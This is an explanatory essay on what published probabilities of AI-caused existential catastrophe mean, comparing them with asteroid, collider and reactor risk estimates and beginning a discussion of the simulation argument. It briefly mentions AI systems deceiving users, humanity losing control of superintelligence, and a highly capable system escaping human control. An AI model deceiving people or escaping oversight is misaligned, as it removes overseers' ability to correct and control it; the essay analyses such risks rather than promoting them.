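# Epistemic Status of Probability Estimates for Existential Catastrophe from AI

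## What a stated probability of AI catastrophe means

"P(doom)" is an informal term for a person's estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI), meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's power over its own future. The term began in the late 2000s as an inside joke among "rationalists", an online community interested in probability and AI. It became widely known after researchers signed an open letter about the danger in 2023, according to Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay hostile to the practice of stating such probabilities. Published values range from 0% for the investor Marc Andreessen, as reported in the same essay, to 99.99% for the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, as reported in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026).

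These numbers reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act according to human goals and values), replied that people in the field really do believe AI could kill everyone, and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) prints the whole post. Hubinger rated the danger from existing models as low but was worried about later systems that improve themselves, and he wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He did not explain how AI might wipe people out, as GDN Online pointed out, so readers of the post could not evaluate the reasoning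 behind his estimate.

The BBC then put Hubinger's figure to Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks. The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton's AI warning* (2026) quotes him as calling 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" and adding that nobody really knows how to give a sensible one. A Chinese account of the same interview, 凤凰网科技's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), reports that he also said an estimate of only 1% would be silly, and that he now expects the danger within ten years rather than 30 to 50. A month earlier, Scribner reports, he had told CNN that anyone who offers such a probability is "just making a wild guess".

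Hinton has no method for arriving at 10%, yet he thinks he knows enough to reject 1%. He confirmed that reading in October, after Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called his usual range of 10% to 20% "not grounded on science". Hinton answered that he was not predicting anything specific but pointing to a serious risk, and that people who heard a bus had a 10% chance of crashing would not get on it. *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) gives that range for "the coming decades", whereas the BBC asked about a single decade. The two statements are consistent only if most of the risk falls in the first ten years or so. That may well be what Hinton thinks, but few people who repeat the figures mention the time frame.

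### Which event, by when, and on what condition

*There's a new chart template that is better than "P(doom)"*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes complaints that people who trade these figures are often talking about different things. Some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include disasters from which humanity recovers. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) nevertheless sets his figure beside the extinction estimates of Hinton and Hubinger. Deadlines also vary. Hubinger's is ten years, while the philosopher Toby Ord, author of *The Precipice*, asked about the period up to 2100. The podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means any time in the future.

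Forecasters who want a question with a checkable answer tend to choose yet another event. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that experts often make predictions too vague to hold them to, insists on an objective measure and a fixed date. He is now part of the Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO), in which AI systems forecast how likely AI is to cause losses of various sizes, up to the death of 10% of the world's population. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) gives their forecasts for that largest loss as under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.

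The death of 10% of people overlaps only partly with existential catastrophe. An engineered pandemic that killed a billion people would count for AIRO, even though humanity could still recover from it. A bloodless and permanent transfer of power to machines would be an existential catastrophe but would not count for AIRO. Extinction meets both definitions, which allows a comparison. If AI kills everyone by 2036, it will also have killed 10% of people by 2050, so anyone who gives the first event a probability above 10% must give the second one above 10% too. Hubinger and the AIRO systems therefore disagree by a factor of at least two, and their different definitions can't explain the disagreement. Amodei's 25% may not conflict with either.

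A stated probability may also depend on a condition. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently. Axios quotes this next to the unconditional estimates, but a reader could agree with him and still think catastrophe unlikely because they expect better alignment or no superintelligence. One contributor to the Forum discussion wants to split P(doom) into the probability of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work) and the probability of doom if AGI arrives. Another objects that the usual figure is not conditional on anything people do about the risk, which makes it look fixed when regulation might change it a great deal.

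A worked example shows how far these choices can move the number. The Forum discussion mentions people who doubt that present language models will lead to AGI but expect real AGI to be hard to align. Suppose, with figures invented for the purpose, that one of them holds the following beliefs:

- AGI has a 5% chance of arriving by 2030 and an 80% chance of arriving by 2100.
- Effective worldwide regulation has a 25% chance of being in place when it comes, whatever the date.
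- Given AGI, humanity permanently loses control with probability 10% under such regulation and 50% without it, which averages to 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.50 = 40%.
- If humanity loses control, everyone dies in half of the cases.

To keep the sums simple, any catastrophe follows soon after AGI, and without AGI there is none.

| Question put to this person | Answer |
|---|---|
| Will AI kill everyone by 2030? | 0.05 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 1% |
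| Will AI cause an existential catastrophe by 2030? | 0.05 × 0.40 = 2% |
| Will AI kill everyone by 2100? | 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 16% |
| Will AI cause an existential catastrophe by 2100? | 0.80 × 0.40 = 32% |
| If AGI arrives, will there be an existential catastrophe? | 40% |
| And if it arrives under effective regulation? | 10% |
| And if it arrives without it? | 50% |

A newspaper could report any of these as this person's P(doom). The largest is fifty times the smallest, even though the person's beliefs have not changed.

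### Frequency, physical chance and credence

Even when the event, date and condition are fixed, "10%" can be any of three kinds of quantity. One is a frequency, the share of cases in a defined set in which something happened. In 1662 the merchant John Graunt calculated from parish death records that about 36 of every 100 children born in London died before their sixth birthday, and anyone with the same records could repeat the calculation.

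A physical chance is a property of a set-up in the world. A radioactive atom, for example, has a one-half chance of decaying within its half-life. Physicists test this claim by counting decays in a large sample, where the frequency should be close to the chance, but each atom has that chance even if nobody observes it.

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Cosmos Institute gives the example of a person who thinks there is a 50% chance that a meeting will be a waste of time. The person has no record of past meetings and relies on some knowledge of the agenda and who will be there. Credences must be coherent, which means, for example, that credences in mutually exclusive outcomes covering every possibility must add up to 1. On the usual view, they must also be updated by Bayes's rule as evidence comes in. Two people can follow these rules and still have very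 different credences in the same outcome.

Every published P(doom) is a credence, or degree of belief. There is no sample of civilizations that built superintelligence from which to calculate a frequency, and no physical theory gives the chance of catastrophe. Frequencies and physics can still inform the credence, as when a doctor uses the records of many patients to estimate one patient's risk.

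### How to check a credence

Calibration is one of three tools for judging credences that come up throughout the debate. It measures how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 17% of the events to which they give a 17% probability happen. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, not of a single forecast. Forecasts can also be calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but does not help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

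A reference class is the set of past cases used to estimate the probability of a new one. Every event belongs to many such sets. Extinction through AI could be classed as a new technology going wrong, a catastrophe for a whole species, or an unprecedented transition in the nature of intelligence, and these suggest quite different probabilities. The philosopher Alan Hájek, whom Cosmos Institute cites on this point, argued that the problem affects credences as much as frequencies, since forming a credence about a one-off event also requires deciding what kind of event it is.

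Proper scoring rules grade forecasts after the fact. Let *p* be the stated probability, and let *x* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. In its common form for yes-or-no questions, the Brier score is

(*p* − *x*)²,

where lower is better. The logarithmic score is

ln *p* if the event happens, and ln(1 − *p*) if it does not,

where higher, meaning closer to zero, is better. A rule is proper if forecasters get the best average score, by their own lights, when they report what they really believe. For the Brier score this takes one line. A forecaster whose true credence is *q* and who reports *p* expects a score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which equals (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The second term does not depend on the report, and the first is smallest when *p* = *q*. Not every plausible-looking rule passes. Suppose the penalty were the plain distance between *p* and *x*. A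 forecaster with a true credence of 10% would then expect a penalty of 0.1 + 0.8*p*, and would do best by reporting zero. A rule like that pays people to hide exactly the small risks that matter here.

The Brier and logarithmic rules, both proper, treat extreme forecasts differently. If no catastrophe comes, a forecaster who said 10% gets a Brier score of 0.01 and one who said 1% gets 0.0001, while their logarithmic scores are about −0.11 and −0.01. If catastrophe does come, their Brier scores are fairly close, at 0.81 and 0.98, while their logarithmic scores are about −2.3 and −4.6. A forecaster who said 0% would get a logarithmic score of minus infinity. The main problem with Andreessen's estimate of zero is that, under Bayes's rule, no evidence could ever raise it. Cosmos Institute calls it a "logical impossibility", which is too strong, because a credence of zero contradicts no rule of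 probability.

### The case for numbers, and the case against

The best-known recent defence of assigning probabilities to one-off events is Scott Alexander's 2024 Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. Alexander argues that the head of an expert team that has studied whether people will land on Mars by 2050 must be allowed to say that it is unlikely. But reaching Pluto by then is also very unlikely, and so is reaching the Andromeda galaxy, which would take new physics. Distinguishing these cases in words would require everyone to agree on a ranked set of adverbs, and percentages already provide a scale with a hundred steps. Space agencies might act differently at 5% and at 25%, though "unlikely" covers both. He rejects the charge of false precision because the best forecasters' exact figures are informative, as events to which they give 23% happen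 closer to 23% of the time than to 20%.

Alexander also argues that a probability need not describe how much the speaker knows. The probability of heads is 50% for a fair coin, and also for a coin suspected of bias in an unknown direction. Similarly, the right answer to whether vaccines cause autism is "no", after dozens of excellent studies. The right answer to whether drinking monkey blood causes autism is also "no", though nobody has studied it because nobody has had reason to suspect it. Listeners who want to know how much evidence supports an answer can ask.

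This is correct, but it has a drawback that the essay barely discusses. Both coins start at 50%, but after eight heads in ten tosses, a person who knows the first coin is fair still says 50%, while a person who began by thinking every degree of bias in the second coin equally likely now says 75%. A single figure doesn't show how far a credence would move under new evidence, which is a large part of what a listener needs to know. Evidence theory, an alternative to ordinary probability, records this separately. A listener can ask about it in conversation, but most of the people who saw Hubinger's post could not.

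Finally, Alexander argues that a number from Samotsvety, a team of leading forecasters, deserves to be called a probability because it behaves like the chance of the event. When the team says, for instance, that a president's impeachment is 17% likely, it is well calibrated at that level, and prediction markets and other good forecasters would give a similar figure. The number rises and falls sensibly with the news, and an oil trader who relied on it would do better over the years than one who picked numbers at random. Anyone with a metaphysical objection, he says, can call it "shmrobability" and use it in the same way.

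Alexander concedes that people hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about Mars or impeachment, but the properties he lists seem to carry over to AI catastrophe less well than this concession implies. Calibration requires a batch of resolved cases, and there is none. The trader's profits require repeated decisions with visible results. Estimates also fail to converge, which Cosmos Institute compares to a roomful of cardiologists looking at the same scans and putting the risk of heart failure anywhere from 0.1% to 99%. Differences of definition explain some of the spread in P(doom), as the worked example suggests, but they cannot explain estimates as far apart as 0% and 99.99%. Sensible movement with the news carries over best, though people disagree about which way a given piece of news should move the estimate.

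*Not Even Wrong* mainly objects that audiences misunderstand stated probabilities. When a market strategist says on CNBC that it is 50/50 whether AI destroys humanity by mid-century, the essay argues, viewers understandably take this as an estimate of how likely the event is, of the kind that Graunt could have given, when the strategist has only reported a state of mind. The essay cites no study of what viewers take away, but the reaction to Hubinger's post fits the complaint. Axios observes that inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something without precedent. Outsiders heard it as they would if Boeing's head of safety announced before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Aircraft safety figures are based on long records of flights, whereas Hubinger had no such record to draw on. Alexander's argument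 from clarity assumes that speaker and listener understand a percentage in the same way, which they apparently did not here.

*Not Even Wrong* goes further, and overreaches, in claiming that a credence need only be coherent, so it cannot be wrong about the world and carries no information about it. The essay points out that no outcome would prove a 30% P(doom) mistaken. That is true, but no outcome would prove a single 30% forecast of rain mistaken either, and people are right to plan around those. Forecasters make thousands of rain forecasts, so bad forecasters are soon found out. The essay's sound objection is therefore that there is no such set of AI catastrophe forecasts to check. That objection applies equally to any other probability given for the same event, including a reassuring one, so Andreessen's 0% is no better tested than Yampolskiy's 99.99%.

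The essay also argues that if P(doom) is a rough heuristic, its defenders should stop multiplying it by the value of humanity's future to decide where money goes, and if it is a serious input to policy, they should hold it to the standards of one. It recommends that researchers instead test narrower, falsifiable claims, such as whether a given way of training models produces deceptive behaviour. Alexander would not object to the tests, but he answers that a probability is the output of reasoning and does not replace it. Reporting that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio puts a global catastrophe at 20% is like reporting that climatologists believe in global warming. It tells people that an informed person found some arguments convincing, and they can then read those arguments.

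### Whether total ignorance means 50%

Near the end of his essay, Alexander makes the stronger claim that a person with zero knowledge about whether AI could destroy the world should put the probability at 50%. He supports this with the third example in his series of coins. Someone sorts the outcomes of a process, which might be a die, a roulette wheel or an election, into two bins and arbitrarily calls one bin "heads" without revealing which. The probability of heads is 50%, even for a person who knows nothing about the process.

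The principle of indifference assigns equal probability to each possibility when there is no reason to prefer one, but the results depend on how the possibilities are divided. If the possibilities are "AI kills everyone" and "AI does not kill everyone", extinction gets 1/2. If they are that AI kills everyone, that AI permanently disempowers people who go on living, or that neither happens, extinction gets 1/3 and existential catastrophe gets 2/3. If someone first assigns 1/2 to existential catastrophe and then divides that equally between its two forms, extinction gets 1/4. In general, splitting "AI does not kill everyone" into *k* possibilities and treating all the possibilities equally gives extinction 1/(*k* + 1), which can be made as close to zero as desired by increasing *k*. The estimates differ even though the person is equally ignorant in each case. Philosophers call this weakness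 the partition problem.

The hidden bins seem to avoid the problem because of how Alexander set them up. Let *r* be the probability that the outcome lands in the first bin. If the label "heads" is equally likely to be on either bin, the probability of heads is *r*/2 + (1 − *r*)/2, which is 1/2 for every value of *r*. "AI destroys the world" is not a randomly assigned label. Everyone knows which outcome it names, so nothing makes that outcome interchangeable with its opposite.

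Alexander offers a reply, though he addresses it to people who find 50% absurd. He says they find it absurd because they know quite a lot. Most technologies have not destroyed the world, and the world has lasted for eons, so the starting point should be low. But AI is more likely to end the world than a new way of cracking walnuts is, so the starting point should be higher than a count of past technologies alone would suggest. A credence is the probability a person reaches after weighing such considerations.

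This is a fair defence of the practice. Anyone who understands the sentence "AI will kill everyone" knows something relevant, and the essay does not need its claim about 50%. But the partition problem remains. Two people who start from different lists of possibilities will end up close together if they have plenty of evidence, but when evidence is scarce, their answers still depend on the lists. Choosing between "technologies so far" and "arrivals of a more intelligent species" as the reference class is much like choosing between lists. The first class has a great many members, almost none of them dangerous to humanity as a whole. The second may have one or two, depending on whether one counts what happened to other animals when humans spread. Someone who starts from the first class might consider 1% a high estimate, while Hinton, who told the BBC that humanity has never before created beings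 that may soon be smarter than itself, considers 1% silly.

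## Catastrophe probabilities from observed frequencies and physical models

Astronomers can estimate how often an asteroid large enough to threaten civilisation should hit Earth, even though nobody has witnessed such an impact. They can do this because small impacts are common enough to count and the laws of gravity let them predict where a known asteroid will be decades from now. Their estimate is a credence, but anyone who uses the same records and physics will get a similar one.

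### From fireballs to a probability per century

The calculation begins with small impacts. In *Decameter-sized Earth impactors*, Chow and Brown (2025) examined 30 years of fireballs recorded by US government satellites. They found 14 objects wider than about 7.5 metres, or 0.467 a year, estimating each one's size from its speed and the energy it released. The largest, roughly 20 metres across, exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 and injured about 1,600 people.

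Small objects hit far more often than large ones, and on logarithmic scales the relation is close to a straight line. One fit to fireball records, listed in *Asteroids Impacting the Solar System Planets and the Moon. II* (2026), is

log₁₀ *N* = 1.568 − 2.70 log₁₀ *D*,

where *N* is the number of impacts per year by objects wider than *D* metres. Every tenfold increase in width makes impacts about 500 times rarer. The US National Science and Technology Council's *National Preparedness Strategy for Near-Earth Object Hazards and Planetary Defense* (2023) treats objects wider than one kilometre as potentially capable of global effects. Setting *D* to 1,000 gives log₁₀ *N* = −6.53, or one impact every 3.4 million years.

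That extends the line to objects 50 times as wide as the one at Chelyabinsk, and it may not fit objects that large. Telescopes provide a separate estimate, since astronomers can see large asteroids long before an impact. *NEOMOD 3* (2024), a model of the near-Earth asteroid population, corrects survey counts for the objects that surveys tend to miss and combines the result with the yearly chance that an asteroid on a near-Earth orbit hits Earth.

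| Width of object | Average interval, extrapolated from fireballs | Average interval, from the telescope census |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10 m | 14 years | 40 years |
| Over 140 m | 17,000 years | 20,000 years |
| Over 1 km | 3.4 million years | 640,000 years |

The two methods nearly agree at 140 metres, a size that can devastate a region. At one kilometre the census gives a rate five times higher, because there are more asteroids above 100 metres than the number of smaller ones suggests. At 10 metres the census gives the lower rate, and Chow and Brown's newer count makes the gap roughly tenfold. They found no sign that a larger asteroid had broken up within the last 10,000 years and sent extra fragments to Earth, so the cause of the gap remains unknown. The census is the better guide for sizes that threaten civilisation, because astronomers have found nearly all of those objects.

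Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025) also checked the middle of the range in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*. They simulated five million asteroids over 150 years, and three hit Earth. Scaled to the real population, that is one impact by an object over 140 metres every 11,000 years. Three hits are too few to expect closer agreement with the figure of 20,000 years. A 1958 estimate was one every 22,000 years, though later estimates have differed from the current figure by up to a factor of ten.

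To get a probability per century, suppose that impacts arrive independently at a steady rate of λ per year. The probability of at least one in *t* years is then

1 − e^(−λ*t*).

With λ = 1/640,000 and *t* = 100, this is 0.016%, or about one in 6,400. That figure would be right if no one had searched for asteroids. By August 2025 astronomers had found 874 near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre and had an estimated 50 left to find, according to NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025), and the National Science and Technology Council reported that none of the known ones was a current threat. If only the undiscovered 5% or so pose a risk, the probability for this century falls to about one in 120,000.

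Even this is the probability of an impact, not of an existential catastrophe. A large impact could throw up enough dust to stop photosynthesis, but as Nugent and colleagues point out, there is little data on global effects, so researchers make do with evidence from volcanic eruptions, nuclear tests and traces of ancient impacts. Whether the survivors could rebuild depends on food stores and governments, which orbital mechanics cannot predict.

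### Asteroid 2024 YR4

A telescope in Chile discovered asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. It was 40 to 90 metres wide, large enough to damage a city but not to threaten civilisation, and it had a small chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032. Three centres, two of them run by NASA and the European Space Agency (ESA), calculated that chance independently. In outline, an analyst takes the range of orbits that fit the observations so far, projects them forward to the possible impact date and finds the share that hit Earth.

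The International Asteroid Warning Network's *Final Notification* (2025) records that the estimated probability of asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting Earth was 1.2% on 27 January 2025 and peaked at 3.1% on 18 February. NASA had never calculated a higher probability for an object of that size or larger. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) reports that the estimate fell to 1.5% on 19 February, to 0.28% after the next night's observations, and then to 0.004%. ESA's estimate peaked at 2.8%, and its *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) describes the rise and sudden fall as a well understood pattern.

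A simplified case shows why the estimated chance of an impact can rise before it falls. Suppose the asteroid's possible positions on the day of the potential impact are spread evenly along a line 80 Earth diameters long, with Earth somewhere on it. The chance of a hit is 1/80, or 1.25%. Better observations shorten the line to 32 diameters, and if Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 1/32, or 3.1%. If another night's data then shortens the line so that Earth is no longer on it, the chance drops to almost nothing.

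The 3.1% estimate was therefore sound, since about three of every hundred asteroids that reach that figure should hit Earth. The estimated chance of a lunar impact likewise rose from 0.8% to 4.3% as the orbit became clearer, until observations by the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026 allowed NASA (2026) to rule out an impact.

On 18 February 2025, a pessimist and an optimist could have disagreed about whether a 3% chance of asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting Earth was cause for alarm. A week later, new observations had reduced the probability to nearly zero. Neither could have continued the argument without rejecting the telescope data or Newtonian mechanics, because both had accepted in advance how each new observation would change the probability.

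### When the argument itself may be wrong

A calculated risk is the probability of catastrophe on the assumption that the calculation is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that when the calculated risk is tiny, the chance of a mistake in the reasoning can matter far more than the result. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the argument is sound. Then

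P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*) P(not *A*),

where P(*X*|*A*) is the probability of *X* if *A* is true. Suppose a report puts the risk of some disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of disaster. The reader's probability should be

(10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶,

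or just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error.

The chance that the report is flawed is, if anything, higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that the top journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Experts also make serious mistakes when the stakes are high. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium.

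An error could mean that the true risk is lower than the report claims, but when the claim is one in a billion, nearly any other value is higher. For estimates near 100%, allowing for error lowers the probability. Yampolskiy's estimate of doom is 99.99%. Suppose, to use invented figures, that his argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and that the chance of doom is 50% if it is. The overall probability of doom is then about 99.5%, which makes survival about 50 times as likely as he says. Andreessen's 0% is P(*X*|*A*), the probability of catastrophe if his argument is sound. Anyone who admits that he might be wrong is left with an overall probability, P(*X*), above zero.

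When an argument gives a middling probability, Ord and colleagues expect the correction for possible flaws in it to be negligible, perhaps the difference between 10% and 10.001%. This assumes the argument is almost certainly sound, and few people would say that of any argument about superintelligence. If an argument for 10% has an even chance of being flawed, the overall probability is 5.5% for someone who would say 1% without the argument, and 20% for someone who would say 30%. Much of the result then depends on P(*X*|not *A*), which cannot be derived from the argument.

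### The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider

Ord and colleagues applied their formula to particle colliders. Critics feared that a collision might create a black hole, turn the planet into an exotic substance called strange matter, or make empty space collapse into a different state. Physicists replied that cosmic rays constantly cause similar collisions, many at much higher energies, and that the Moon and stars have survived them.

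A 1999 analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States used a version of this reply to put the risk from strange matter below two in a billion per year. If each of the analysis's roughly 30 steps had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the reported risk.

In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the safety argument. Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because even in a universe where planets are often destroyed, all observers would be on the planets that remained. Their corrected calculation put the risk below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original bound. The machine was apparently safe even though the safety argument was flawed, which is relevant to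 choosing a value for P(*X*|not *A*).

The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) was stronger. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued in 2008 that any black holes it produced would evaporate immediately. If that physics was wrong, stable black holes would probably carry an electric charge, and Earth would have stopped similar ones produced by cosmic rays long ago without being harmed. If the black holes were both stable and neutral, either they would take longer than Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or similar black holes would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Each argument applies if the previous one fails, so a single mistake would not invalidate the whole case.

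Giddings and Mangano's paper gave no probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. Such a figure might be defensible as P(*X*|*A*), but as P(*X*) it would require more confidence in human reasoning than any published argument deserves.

Ord and colleagues asked how reliable the safety case would need to be. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the probability of destroying Earth, which then had 6.5 billion people, had to be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the safety case had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without further argument, and concluded that the safety report should not be treated as final.

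That seems too severe, because no established theory predicted a black hole that would destroy the planet, and the cosmic rays would still be evidence of safety if some step in the paper failed. A figure well under 0.15% is therefore easy to defend, but it is still a judgement, which physicists had to make even for one of the best understood systems in science.

### Multiplying failure rates in nuclear reactors

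By the early 1970s, too few reactor accidents had occurred to give a useful estimate of how often meltdowns happen, but engineers had records of how often pumps, valves and pipes fail. A team under Norman Rasmussen used such records in the Reactor Safety Study, completed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975. The team traced the chains of failures that could melt a reactor's core and used the records to estimate the probability of each failure. It multiplied the probabilities along each chain, added the results, and arrived at about one meltdown per 20,000 years of reactor operation.

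In an invented example, a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, and either of two backup pumps can prevent a meltdown. Each pump fails to start one time in 100. If the failures are independent, the yearly risk of a meltdown is 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100, or one in ten million. If something such as a flood also disables both pumps together one time in 1,000, the risk is about 11 times as high, although each pump is only slightly less reliable.

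In 1979, four years after the study appeared, a core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. American power reactors had run for only a few hundred reactor-years by then, so the study implied at most a few per cent chance of a meltdown in that time. Chernobyl followed in 1986, and three reactors melted down at Fukushima in 2011 after a tsunami flooded their backup generators. In total, five cores melted in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, or one per 4,000, which is five times the study's rate. Counting Fukushima as a single accident lowers the ratio to about three. The comparison is loose because the study examined two American designs and Chernobyl's was very different.

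An error of three to five times is serious for a regulator but much smaller than the spread in P(doom) estimates. Although the event itself had almost no record, the study's method produced a usable estimate because the parts had records. Engineers then learned from the accidents which chains of events they had underestimated.

### Whether AI catastrophe can have an estimate of this kind

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that neither observed frequencies nor a physical model can support such estimates for AI. They write that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic by induction from past cases or by deduction from a model of how the world works. Without either, they say, the forecaster can only ask for trust. They argue that no track record could justify that trust and that governments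 should not act on such numbers.

Narayanan and Kapoor place events on a spectrum according to how well past cases predict them. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it uses for comparison. A country leaving the eurozone is harder still to predict, though it resembles other failed negotiations and broken treaties. Extinction through AI is much harder to predict than any of these. People have proposed animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

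They make an exception for asteroids, whose risk can be deduced because an impact is a purely physical event. Progress in AI depends on inventions and on how societies govern them, and nobody has equations for either. Some researchers have estimated how much computation human-level AI would need by assuming that it matches the brain, but that assumption is much weaker than anything in the asteroid model, and it has no bearing on loss of control. A reader commenting below the essay adds that astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids as if humans did nothing, and then ask how much deflecting them would help. AI has no such baseline, because companies create the risk and try to make their products controllable as part of the same work.

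These arguments make a strong case that nobody can calculate P(doom) the way astronomers calculate impact rates. They don't show that no estimate is possible, and parts of the essay imply that one is. Narayanan and Kapoor call the lack of a reference class "a matter of degree, not kind". If so, poor reference classes should give weak evidence and a wide range of answers, and the essay's claim that "none of those tell us anything" is too strong. They also say that governments don't worry much about alien invasions, and they expect readers to dismiss an unexplained forecast of an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years. Readers should dismiss it, but doing so means assigning a low probability to an event with no past cases and no theory from which to deduce its probability.

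Their asteroid exception also depends on more than observation and physics, contrary to what they suggest. Observation and physics give the rate of impacts, but the chance that an impact would permanently end civilisation depends on how people behave in a disaster unlike any in history, much as AI risk does. Two people who agree on every orbit but put that chance at 0.1% and 10% will differ a hundredfold in their estimates of existential risk from asteroids. Few people notice this difference because the impact is so improbable that both estimates are tiny.

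*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers also lacked large statistical trials when they warned against the 1986 launch that killed its crew. The paper argues that risk managers routinely work with imprecise and contested probabilities that experts derive from qualitative judgement. That is true, but the engineers knew what the part they feared was made of and had seen it damaged on earlier flights. The nuclear study likewise worked because its components had failed many times before. A similar chain for AI would include some steps that researchers can already test, such as whether a model deceives its users, and others with no record, such as what a system far more capable than people would do if it could escape human control.

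Narayanan and Kapoor describe their objection as empirical and allow that it could change. For now, it applies to anyone who presents a P(doom), high or low, as though it were an asteroid estimate. When the impact probability for asteroid 2024 YR4 was 3.1%, everyone involved knew which observations would change the figure and by how much. People who put P(doom) at 1% and at 30% share no such calculation, so the same news about AI can leave them as far apart as before.

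## Probabilities that we live in a simulation or are a random fluctuation

We can calculate some probabilities with a formula but have no agreed way to check the result. The simulation hypothesis is that a computer simulation produces everything we experience. A Boltzmann brain is an observer that forms, with false memories of an orderly past, when matter happens to fluctuate into the right arrangement. Under certain assumptions, simulated people or Boltzmann brains would vastly outnumber ordinary people, and simple arithmetic then implies that you are almost certainly one of them. Most people who write about these arguments reject that conclusion, but they disagree about which step is wrong.

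### The simulation argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the simulation argument in 2003. Bostrom's *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025) restates its conclusion, which is that at least one of the following is true:

1. Humanity is very likely to go extinct before it reaches a "posthuman" stage, at which it would have most of the technology that physical laws allow.
2. Any posthuman civilisation is extremely unlikely to run a significant number of "ancestor simulations", meaning simulations of its own evolutionary history.
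3. We are almost certainly living in a computer simulation.

The reasoning starts from a count of people. Suppose that a share *p* of civilisations become posthuman, that these run *N* ancestor simulations each on average, and that every history, simulated or original, contains *H* people. For each original history there are then *pN* simulated ones on average, so the fraction of all people who live in simulations is

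*f* = *pNH*/(*pNH* + *H*) = *pN*/(*pN* + 1).

If only one civilisation in 1,000 becomes posthuman and *N* is a million, then *pN* is 1,000 and *f* is 1,000/1,001, or 99.9%. With the same *N*, *p* would have to be one in a million or less for at least half of all people to live in original histories. So *f* is close to 1 unless *p* or *N* is extremely small, and those two exceptions are the first and second alternatives.

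*N* could be enormous. In a draft of *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, Bostrom (2001) estimated that simulating the entire mental history of humankind would take at most about 10³⁵ operations. A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10⁴² operations a second, enough to simulate ten million such histories every second.

The *H* in the formula cancels only if civilisations that run simulations had about as many people in their early history as civilisations that don't. If the latter had 1,000 times as many, *f* in the example would drop from 99.9% to about 50%. Bostrom and Marcin Kulczycki published a patch for this gap in 2011.

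### From a fraction to a credence

The count gives the fraction of people who live in simulations. Bostrom uses a principle of indifference to turn this fraction into a credence. If you know that a fraction *x* of the people with experiences like yours live in simulations, and you have no other information about whether you do, your credence that you do should be *x*.

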